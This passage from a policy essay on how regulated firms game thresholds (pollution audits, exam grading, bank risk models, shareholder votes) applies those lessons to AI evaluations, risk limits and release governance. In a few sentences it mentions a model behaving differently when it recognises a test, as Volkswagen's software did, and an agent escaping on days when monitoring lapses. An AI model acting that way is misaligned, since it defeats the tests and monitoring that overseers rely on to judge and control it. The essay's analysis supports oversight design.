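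Plants responded to the new system by polluting less, and six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall effect, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason not to cap the readings, because those plants had also polluted heavily at other times.

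Yet the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator's penalties explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so more accurate measurement gave it little reason to cut pollution.

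The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and had benefits of $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive and warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers who did the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Teachers and the pass mark

A tester can have a stake in the result without being paid for it. High school students in New York have to pass the state's Regents exams to graduate, and teachers used to grade the exams at their own schools. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff found in 2019 that far more students scored exactly the pass mark of 65 than just below it. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. Teachers seem to have done this more to help students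 who had narrowly failed than because of bonuses or pressure on schools. A student whose score they raised was about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate.

The state had made this easier by requiring schools to regrade maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. Most of the excess at 65 disappeared when the state banned this regrading in 2011. The rest disappeared after New York City stopped letting teachers grade exams from their own schools. As in Gujarat, separating the grader from the person being graded worked where general rules about honesty had not.

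### How far the comparison with AI evaluations goes

AI developers also know their tests in advance, and they usually run, or pay someone else to run, the tests that decide whether a model needs more safeguards. Employees who have worked on a model for months may want it to pass for the same reasons the New York teachers wanted their students to pass. Illinois's new audits could help, but if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old one. A state could instead assign auditors, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

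This would be harder than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms took part each year. Few teams can test whether a model helps with bioweapons, and most would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest giving auditors assignments of more than a year if starting with a new client is expensive, and that seems sensible here too.

Rechecks like those in Gujarat, where engineers measured the same pollutant at the same outlet as the auditors, would catch an AI developer that misreported its scores but not one that used a bad test. Finding out whether a test predicts what happens outside the laboratory requires something like the West Virginia team's drive through California. Road and laboratory emissions can be compared directly because both are measured in grams of nitrogen oxides. For the most serious AI risks, there is no agreed equivalent. Researchers cannot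 give a model to a thousand would-be terrorists to see how many produce a pathogen. If no attack happens, the model may be harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

Some abilities are easier to observe. A developer's usage records can show how well a model writes software for customers, much as a fuel meter shows what a car burns. They might also reveal that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's software did, even if the developer hadn't planned it. But the records only cover ordinary use, so they might not reveal that a model would help with a pathogen, because users might never ask it to.

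A recheck of an AI test can give a different score even when everyone reports honestly, because the score depends on the prompts, tools and number of attempts. Auditors and engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of misreporting. To pay AI evaluators for accuracy in the same way, a regulator would have to standardise the test conditions, which would also make it easier for developers to tune their models for the test.

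## Risk limits and what happens when firms score their own risk

A risk limit deals with harm more directly than a compute threshold or a test score, because lawmakers who set one decide how likely a disaster is allowed to be. Regulators of food, aircraft and nuclear reactors have used such limits for decades. But checking a risk against the limit requires an estimate of that risk, and the firm seeking approval often makes the estimate.

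### One in a million

American food law bans additives that cause cancer, but it lets farmers treat livestock with a cancer-causing drug if an approved test detects no residue in the meat. A more sensitive test detects smaller residues, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the test must be, and therefore how small a cancer risk it could ignore.

The FDA took its first figure for acceptable cancer risk from Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan (1961), who were working out how to test whether a substance is safe. They defined "virtual safety" as a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, without explaining how they chose the number. Mantel later said they "just pulled it out of a hat", according to Kelly's *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991).

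The FDA proposed this limit, 1 in 100 million, in 1973, but its 1977 rule allowed a risk of 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, a set of notes on the FDA's notices, quotes the reasons the agency gave in 1979. The agency thought the stricter limit restricted useful drugs without doing much for public health. It wanted the highest limit that didn't significantly increase cancer risk. It had difficulty choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and picked 1 in a million because it was more cautious.

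If all 330 million Americans faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, about 330 of them would get cancer as a result, or roughly four a year. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 400 cases a year, and at Mantel and Bryan's figure, there would be about one every 25 years. The FDA could reasonably call four cases a year insignificant in a country this large, but the calculation gives no reason to choose 1 in a million over other limits.

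The FDA had described a risk of 1 in a million as "essentially zero" and had specifically said that this was not a definition of acceptable risk. Other agencies nevertheless began to use it as the highest risk they would accept, for example when cleaning up hazardous waste. Kelly, a toxicology consultant, objects mainly to this later use and compares it to limiting motorway traffic to one mile per hour because instruments can't distinguish slower cars from parked ones. A review of 132 federal decisions, which Kelly cites, found that regulators in practice accepted risks of about 1 in 10,000.

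Kelly also complains that the number got almost no public debate, and counts only two comments on the FDA's proposal. But in its 1979 notice, the FDA mentions "many comments" against the stricter figure, so there was probably more debate than Kelly allows. In 1987 the FDA tied its definition of "no residue" to the 1 in a million risk. It deleted that definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* after the Justice Department concluded that the definition was not legally supportable.

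### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators had accident statistics to start from. Their best-known limit is that any failure condition that would destroy an aircraft should occur less than once per billion flight hours. The usual derivation is

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Aviation regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems, rather than pilots or weather, caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the risk from aircraft systems.

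According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of one per 10 million was meant to make new aircraft four times safer. In the other account, new aircraft only had to match the existing record. Both accounts divide the target by 100 to get the limit for each failure condition, which assumes that an aircraft has about 100 such conditions. If it had 1,000 and each just met the limit, the total risk from its systems would be ten times the target.

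Test flights can't practically confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers multiply the failure rates of parts instead. If three independent hydraulic systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. But if one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables all three, such as a fire where the pipes run side by side, the chance is about one in a million. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore doesn't rely on the number alone. Under its circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

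The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals use other dangers as the benchmark, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to set a limit from accident statistics. For an average person living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to either the risk of sudden death from other accidents or the risk of dying of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal works out at 5 in 10 million a year. The 0.1% was a judgement about what people would regard as negligible.

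Plant operators estimate their risk by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves with the rates of human error. The commission also uses a working figure of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a century for a country with 100 reactors. It treats the goals as guidance for its decisions, and a plant doesn't get a licence just because its estimate is low enough.

### The missing half of AI's risk limits

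Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that AI companies did not seem to use risk limits and had instead defined the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release. The researchers distinguish two ways to use a risk limit. A company can compare a model's estimated risk with the limit and decide on that basis, or it can use the limit to work out which abilities should trigger safeguards. They favour the second way for now because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They also think governments are better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

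Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone kill more than 50 people. If a company thinks that a model with a certain skill would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, it needs safeguards that stop at least nine out of ten such attacks. This calculation gives a reason for the safeguard requirement, but the reason is only as good as the two probabilities used. Most test cutoffs in company policies have no such reason behind them.

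The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similarly indirect approach. Companies that sign it define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Companies may add estimates of risk to these definitions, but the code doesn't set a maximum probability.

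SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but sets no probability. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so one company might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance material while another ignores anything below 1 in 50. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model helped with 30 separate attacks that injured ten people each, none of them would count, even though 300 people were injured in total. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer can lower its assessed risk by arguing that a model's advice was already on the internet.

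None of the company frameworks described earlier sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. A complete limit would also need to specify a time period and what it applies to, such as each model or the whole industry. If a regulator allowed each model a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and companies ran 100 such models, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be about 1% a year. Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem by dividing the overall risk limit for an aircraft by 100 to set the limit for each type of failure.

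### Why AI has no accident record to build on

If nothing has gone wrong in *n* years of operation, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 100 advanced models had each run for three years without a catastrophe, those 300 model-years would be compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 100 per model-year. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

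Even those years would be weak evidence about the next model. An airliner flies for decades with much the same parts, while AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones. AI failures are also less independent, because a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards works on every copy of that model.

The nuclear method looks more promising, because a company can measure how often its filters and monitors miss a harmful request. Suppose a filter misses 1% of test attacks and a separate monitor also misses 1%. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but unlike a pump failure in a nuclear plant, a real attack can be designed to defeat both safeguards. The calculation also depends on facts unrelated to the model, such as how many people want to release a pathogen.

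A developer that had to meet a risk limit would therefore have to fill many gaps with its own judgement. If it multiplies four probabilities to estimate a risk and sets each one 25% too low, its estimate will be less than a third of the correct figure.

### How German banks scored their own loans

Bank regulators have already tried letting firms supply the risk estimates that determine their own obligations. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under the older rules, a German bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company without collateral. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect there in 2007, let banks calculate the requirement from their own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within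 a year.

A bank couldn't use its models until the supervisor approved them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a similar bargain, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and lets government bodies verify the results. The approval requirement arguably gave bank supervisors more power.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined what the banks reported from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new model-based method, but those 45 made about half of the loans. The supervisor approved the models in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under each method. The bank had to estimate default probabilities for both groups of loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for loans under the new method.

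Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had already moved its loan to the new method. This let the researchers compare two estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The result held after the researchers controlled for differences between banks in each year.

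The defaults went the other way. In 2008–2012, between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans under the new method defaulted each year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the others. The recession can't explain this, because the same banks were fairly accurate about their other loans and the gap persisted through the recovery. Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans under the new method by the default probability that the bank had reported:

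| Reported default probability | Actual default rate compared with reported | Capital per €100 at the reported rate | Capital per €100 at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest mistakes would produce part of this pattern, because loans that a model scores too low end up in the top row. But loans that it scores too high should then end up in the bottom row, and more borrowers defaulted there too than the banks had reported. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they had to hold for these loans.

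The capital requirement rose smoothly with the reported probability of default, so the banks had no threshold to stay below. Kolber's smoothing removes the reason to stop at a particular number but not the reason to report a lower one, which here applied to every loan. Banks understated the probability most for the safest-looking loans, where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower probabilities for the same company than banks with plenty.

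Most of the problem was in new loans. The banks don't seem to have rewritten their estimates for old ones, which a supervisor would have noticed. Among loans under the new method, estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for those made in the year before it. A loan officer could make a new loan look safer by, for example, leaving out of the model that he had heard the company's managers were struggling.

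Honest mistakes could also explain why the loans looked too safe. If several banks assess a company honestly, the one that underestimates the risk most may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the loans on its books will tend to look safer than they are. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that it fully explains the results, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new method (8.8% on average, compared with 7.9%) and so apparently knew that these loans were risky. They don't suggest that this was outright fraud. Even honest mistakes are worrying for AI, because if five developers estimate the risk of releasing similar models, the one that underestimates it most is likely to release first.

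The supervisors didn't notice because they had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. Suppose a bank reports a 0.06% default probability for each of 100 companies, but the true figure is 0.53%, as in the top row of the table. There is a 59% chance that none defaults in a given year. With 1,000 independent companies, an average of about five would default each year, while the bank's figure implies fewer than one, so the supervisor could catch the error in a single year. AI regulators would have only a small sample to work with for a long time.

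### Shrinking for the last day of the year

Banks can also lower a risk score without changing their own risk estimates. Since 2016, the most important global banks have had to hold extra capital based on a score calculated from 13 indicators of their size and connections. The score sorts them into buckets, and moving up a bucket adds between 0.5% and 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to its capital requirement. For a bank with €500 billion of such assets, that is at least €2.5 billion. The requirement jumps at each boundary between buckets, and regulators measure most banks' indicators on one day, at the end of the business year.

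In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz studied 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared each bank's derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate) at the end of the year with those it held in the quarters before and after. Banks that expected to be just below a boundary had the most to gain from a temporary cut, so the researchers compared them with banks that were above a boundary or far from one.

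Before the extra capital requirement, the two groups behaved alike. Afterwards, the banks just below a boundary cut their year-end derivatives by significantly more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end drop to the rule, nearly half of the total. This is the face value of the contracts, which is far more than the banks could lose on them, but it amounts to 3% to 5% of the world market. The researchers are more cautious about repos, a form of short-term borrowing, because those results depended more on how they accounted for each bank's type of business.

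The contracts really did disappear from the banks' books, but this did little for safety during the rest of the year. It may also have affected honest banks, because scores are relative. When a few banks shrink for the day, the others look more important and may have to hold more capital.

In 2024 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators behind these rules, proposed calculating the scores from averages over the year. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of such behaviour. Their objection is hard to accept for derivatives, given the comparison before and after 2016, but it is more plausible for repos. The Basel Committee still used year-end data for its 2025 assessment.

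### The 620 cutoff

A cutoff in FICO scores, which summarise American borrowers' credit histories, prompted a dispute about how cutoffs affect scrutiny. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and higher scores indicate lower risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders sold many of their loans to investors, who were advised to be careful with borrowers below 620.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this rule of thumb to test whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they can sell the loan. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are nearly identical, so any jump in defaults at 620 should come from the lenders. The data covered more than a million home loans that lenders had sold to investors in 2001–2006. Among loans with little paperwork on the borrower's income, there were more than twice as many just above 620 as just below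 it. Those just above defaulted more often, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on an average of 5%, even though they should have been slightly safer. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had stopped looking closely at borrowers whose loans were easy to sell. Loans with full paperwork had a similar cutoff at 600 but no significant jump in defaults, which fits that conclusion because lenders had less left to find out about those borrowers.

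Bubb and Kaufman point out in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that this study included only loans that lenders had sold. Suppose lenders make 100 loans at a credit score of 619 and sell 90, and make 200 at 620 and sell 180. The study would count twice as many loans at 620, but lenders sell 90% of their loans on both sides of the cutoff, so they have no more reason to be careless above it.

Their own data also included loans that lenders had kept. For ordinary-sized mortgages from 2003 to 2007, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share of loans sold fell by 0.6 points. They trace the cutoff to a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac, a large government-backed buyer of mortgages, told lenders to do a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one from 620 to 660 and a particularly detailed one below 620. Mortgage software later used the same numbers.

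A careful lender could also have a cutoff like this. Suppose a detailed review of a $200,000 loan costs $2,000 and catches a fifth of the borrowers who would default, all of whom would repay nothing. The review pays for itself only when the chance of default is above 5%. The lender therefore reviews applicants just above that risk, which lowers the default rate among the loans it approves to about 4%, and skips the review for applicants just below it, whose default rate stays at about 5%. As a result, the borrowers with slightly better scores default more often, even if the lender never sells a loan.

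Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, since only private investors, not government-backed buyers, followed the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the ordinary-sized loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that the cutoff persisted in 2008–2009, after the private market had shut down. Keys and colleagues also cited evidence from New Jersey and Georgia, where the jump in the number of loans shrank while strict lending laws were in force. But those laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws didn't change the share of loans sold.

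Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the jump at 620, but that doesn't mean selling loans was harmless. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, by Rajan, Seru and Vig, shows how loan sales can make a default model unreliable.

One model was built on loans from a period when lenders sold few of their loans. It underpredicted defaults once lenders sold many, especially for borrowers with low credit scores and little paperwork. A score that predicts risk well can stop predicting it well after people begin to act on the score.

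With a compute threshold, models get closer scrutiny above the line instead of below it. If models just below 10^26 FLOP later cause more incidents than models just above it, the extra assessments may be working, or developers may be keeping their riskier models below the line. As with the mortgages, to tell which, a regulator would need to know what the developers did on each side.

### What the banking remedies would require for AI

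After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the committee's 2017 reforms, a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method requires €8 billion and the bank's models give €4 billion, the bank has to hold €5.8 billion. The committee also raised the minimum default probability for corporate loans from 0.03% to 0.05%. This second minimum is much weaker, since the average reported probability in the top row of the German table was already 0.06%.

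A floor like the first one needs a standard estimate that doesn't come from the firm. Bank regulators could base theirs on decades of data on defaults. An AI regulator that assigned every model above 10^26 FLOP a standard risk of, say, 1 in 1,000 a year would be guessing, and the floor would be only as reliable as that guess. A floor on safeguards would be more practical. For example, every developer above a compute or capability threshold would have to protect its model's weights and allow outside testing, and a low estimate of its own risk could excuse it only from further measures. This would impose unnecessary requirements on some harmless models, as the bank floor does on some safe loans.

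Averaging works only if regulators measure often enough. If a bank normally has €100 billion of some indicator and cuts it to €80 billion for the last five days of the year, its year-end score is based on €80 billion. An average of four quarter-ends gives €95 billion, and a daily average gives €99.7 billion. For AI, the equivalent would be to check safeguards using continuous logs instead of relying on a test before release or a quarterly report. But an average suits a bank's size better than it suits AI risk. A developer that monitors its agents 360 days a year has a good average, but an agent could still escape on one of the other five days, so regulators should also look at the worst day when they assess safeguards.

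Better supervision is a third remedy. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. There are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, but also fewer people who can check their work. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models themselves would be enough, because banks would still adapt to whatever the models measured.

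Their study suggests that a regulator could check a developer's risk estimate more cheaply by comparing it with estimates from people who gain nothing from a low one. The regulator could ask several developers and independent evaluators to estimate the risk of the same model, as two banks did for the same borrower, and investigate a developer whose figure is consistently the lowest. It could also look for the equivalent of the interest rate, a number that a company has to get right for its own business. If a developer reports a negligible risk of catastrophe but its insurer charges a high premium to cover it, the regulator has good reason to ask why.

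## Voting records on approval majorities and quorums

Test scores and risk estimates stop or start a release only when someone acts on them. If a committee must approve the release, the required majority and the quorum are two more numeric thresholds.

### Who has to agree to a release

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the release of a model that might need stronger safeguards required approval from both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. They had to share their decision with the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but neither body voted on it. Changes to the policy itself required the board's approval, and the board only had to consult the Trust.

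At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards, but it only advises. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power on paper. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

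The European Union's scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, also only advises. It can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to investigate or to apply the stricter rules for systemic risk.

Formal power to say no may not be enough. In November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board, the smallest possible majority, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026), Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

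### Anthropic's Trust and who can overrule it

Anthropic's Trust is supposed to be harder to bypass. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final November prospectus, reports that this majority is four of the seven directors, though one of the four seats requires an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, where a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes.

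The Trust can't veto a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a planned release was reckless, they could advise against it. If the company ignored them, they could replace directors and hope that the new board overruled Amodei. This might change a long-term policy, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

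The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the charter in force before the share sale, reports that the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break ties.

The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. Zinner reports that one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its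 S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

Stockholders have had a way to overrule the Trust from the start. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required supermajority grows over time because the company's commitment should get firmer as its technology gets more powerful. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, quotes one route that required 85% of the general voting power, not counting the Trust's own stock. Another route required separate majorities of particular classes of stock. By October 2026, the charter allowed the Trust's special share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. The blogger known as loops concluded that any way around the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

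The founders' new share changes the effect of any such supermajority. If the 85% rule applied to today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the ordinary shares. Everyone else together has 49.9%, so they couldn't reach even a bare majority without the founders.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, a safeguard that once depended on broad agreement among investors now depends on two groups inside the company. Employees could refuse to back the founders, but most also own shares and want the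 company to succeed, and in OpenAI's crisis the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote their share, and if they can't agree, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. With three left, any two could control 50.1% of the vote, but if one of the three left, the founders would lose that control 90 days later. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so new shareholders couldn't replace all their elected directors at once.

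### How many of five reviewers should have to approve

Suppose a company gives five independent reviewers a vote on each release. Each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models and wrongly rejects 20% of safe ones. The formula used for the 40-task test also gives the chance that exactly *k* of them approve an unsafe model:

P(*k*) = C(5, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(5 − *k*)

A majority wrongly approves when *k* is 3, 4 or 5, which has a probability of 5.12% + 0.64% + 0.03%, or about 5.8%. The same calculation gives the other rules:

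| Approvals needed | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote of five reviewers makes both kinds of error much rarer than a single reviewer does. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrongful approvals but blocks two-thirds of the safe models, so a company that adopted it would face constant pressure to get around it. As with the test cutoffs, the best rule depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

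If any one of the five reviewers could send an alert, the panel would miss 0.03% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 67% of safe ones. That would be a terrible rule for banning models, but it might be tolerable if an alert only makes a regulator take a closer look.

The company can also resubmit a rejected model to new reviewers. If it can try up to three panels, each deciding by majority, the chance that at least one approves an unsafe model is 1 − (1 − 0.058)³, or about 16%, almost as high as with a single reviewer. A simple remedy is to require more votes the second time. If only a unanimous second panel can reverse a rejection, and there is no third, the chance of wrongful approval stays at about 5.8%.

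### Why shared information weakens the figures

These figures assume that the reviewers err independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same report from the company's own testers. Suppose that for 10% of unsafe models, the report misses the danger and all five reviewers approve. Of the other 90%, each reviewer independently approves one in nine. Each reviewer still approves 20% of unsafe models overall.

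But the majority now approves 11% of unsafe models instead of 5.8%, and unanimity approves 10% instead of 0.03%. Requiring all five signatures hardly helps, because in the dangerous cases nobody sees a reason to object. Fresh panels also matter less. Using three panels in turn would raise wrongful approvals from 11% to only 13%, since the new reviewers read the same flawed report.

When reviewers share mistakes, a unanimity rule also blocks fewer safe releases. If the report leads every reviewer to reject the same 10% of safe models, and they otherwise err independently, as above, the rule blocks 50% of safe releases instead of 67%. A company whose reviewers rarely disagree may conclude that they are reliable when they are only making the same mistakes.

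Adding reviewers therefore helps less than adding sources of information. Two reviewers who run their own tests may catch more problems than ten who read the same summary. If each of Anthropic's two signatories wrongly approved 20% of unsafe models, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve the same model only 4% of the time. But the signatories are co-founders who work from the same reports, so their judgments are far from independent.

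Reviewers may also vote differently when the rule changes. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring a unanimous jury can make wrongful convictions more likely. The same reasoning applies when five reviewers must all approve a model and one of them has seen a warning sign. Her vote affects the outcome only if the other four approve. If safe and unsafe models are equally common and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, four approvals make the model 256 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Her own warning cuts that to 64. Unless she thinks a wrongful approval is more than 64 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, she should ignore her warning and approve. But if every reviewer reasons this way, the other four approvals are much weaker evidence of safety than she assumed.

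She may well think a wrongful approval is that much worse when the risk is catastrophic. But the effect gives companies a reason to collect each reviewer's written opinion before anyone knows how the others will vote, and to send those opinions to whoever makes the final decision.

### Close votes in American companies

Shareholder votes can show whether the people who run a vote influence its result, because there are thousands of them. A few approval votes at AI companies would be too small a sample. Managers of American companies regularly ask shareholders to approve proposals such as pay plans. If nobody interfered, narrow wins and narrow losses should be about equally common, with a proposal about as likely to get 50.5% of the vote as 49.5%.

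*Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (Listokin 2008) found that managers were overwhelmingly more likely to win a vote narrowly than to lose narrowly. Such a pattern can be strong evidence that the results are not due to chance. For example, if 50 close votes were all coin tosses, the chance that managers would win 45 or more would be about two in a billion.

This is bunching again, but here the favourable side is above the cutoff. Managers may also withdraw proposals that are sure to fail, which would explain a shortage of narrow losses but not an excess of narrow wins.

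In a 2007 version of the paper, Listokin listed several possible explanations. Managers can spend the company's money on campaigning and have better information about how the vote is going. They might also buy votes, count them selectively or choose when to close the polls. In the published version, he is somewhat more specific, writing that managers get highly accurate information about the likely result at some point, probably near the close of voting, and act on it. Most of these tactics don't require fraud. A manager who knows before voting closes that a proposal has 49% can call large shareholders who haven't voted, while an opponent who can't see the count doesn't know that those calls matter.

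Babenko, Choi and Sen later estimated that managers change the outcome of about 65% of the proposals heading for a narrow defeat. At that rate, 100 proposals heading for a narrow win and 100 heading for a narrow loss would end as 165 wins and 35 losses. They found that managers did this by adjourning the meeting and campaigning selectively. The pattern was stronger at companies with few institutional investors, and for proposals that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended rejecting. Share prices also tended to rise when a management proposal failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers were rescuing proposals good for shareholders.

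The count is also less exact than a 50% threshold implies. According to slides by Yermack, a finance professor, 4% to 5% of the votes cast in corporate elections are illegitimate "over-votes". These can occur when a broker lends out a customer's shares and both the customer and the borrower vote. A 2005 study of 341 companies found over-voting at every one. Suppose the quorum is half of all shares and the owners of 48% take part. If 5% of the votes cast are over-votes, the count comes to 50.5%, and the meeting wrongly appears to have a quorum.

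Whoever runs a five-member safety committee can use the same tactics as a company's managers, even though so few votes won't be miscounted. A chief executive who hears that the committee is leaning three to two against a release can postpone the meeting, order another test and talk to the least certain member. The new test might be a good idea, but if the company orders extra tests only when it is about to lose, the process continues until the company gets the answer it wants. The committee could prevent this by fixing the meeting date and required tests in advance, and by recording every postponement and its reasons.

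### How quorums reward people who stay away

A quorum is meant to stop a small group from deciding for everyone, but it also lets opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. Suppose 1,000 people can vote on a proposal and at least 500 must take part. If 420 supporters and 300 opponents vote, the proposal passes. If all the opponents stay home, only 420 people vote and the proposal fails. If 100 opponents vote no, turnout reaches 520 and the proposal passes by 420 to 100.

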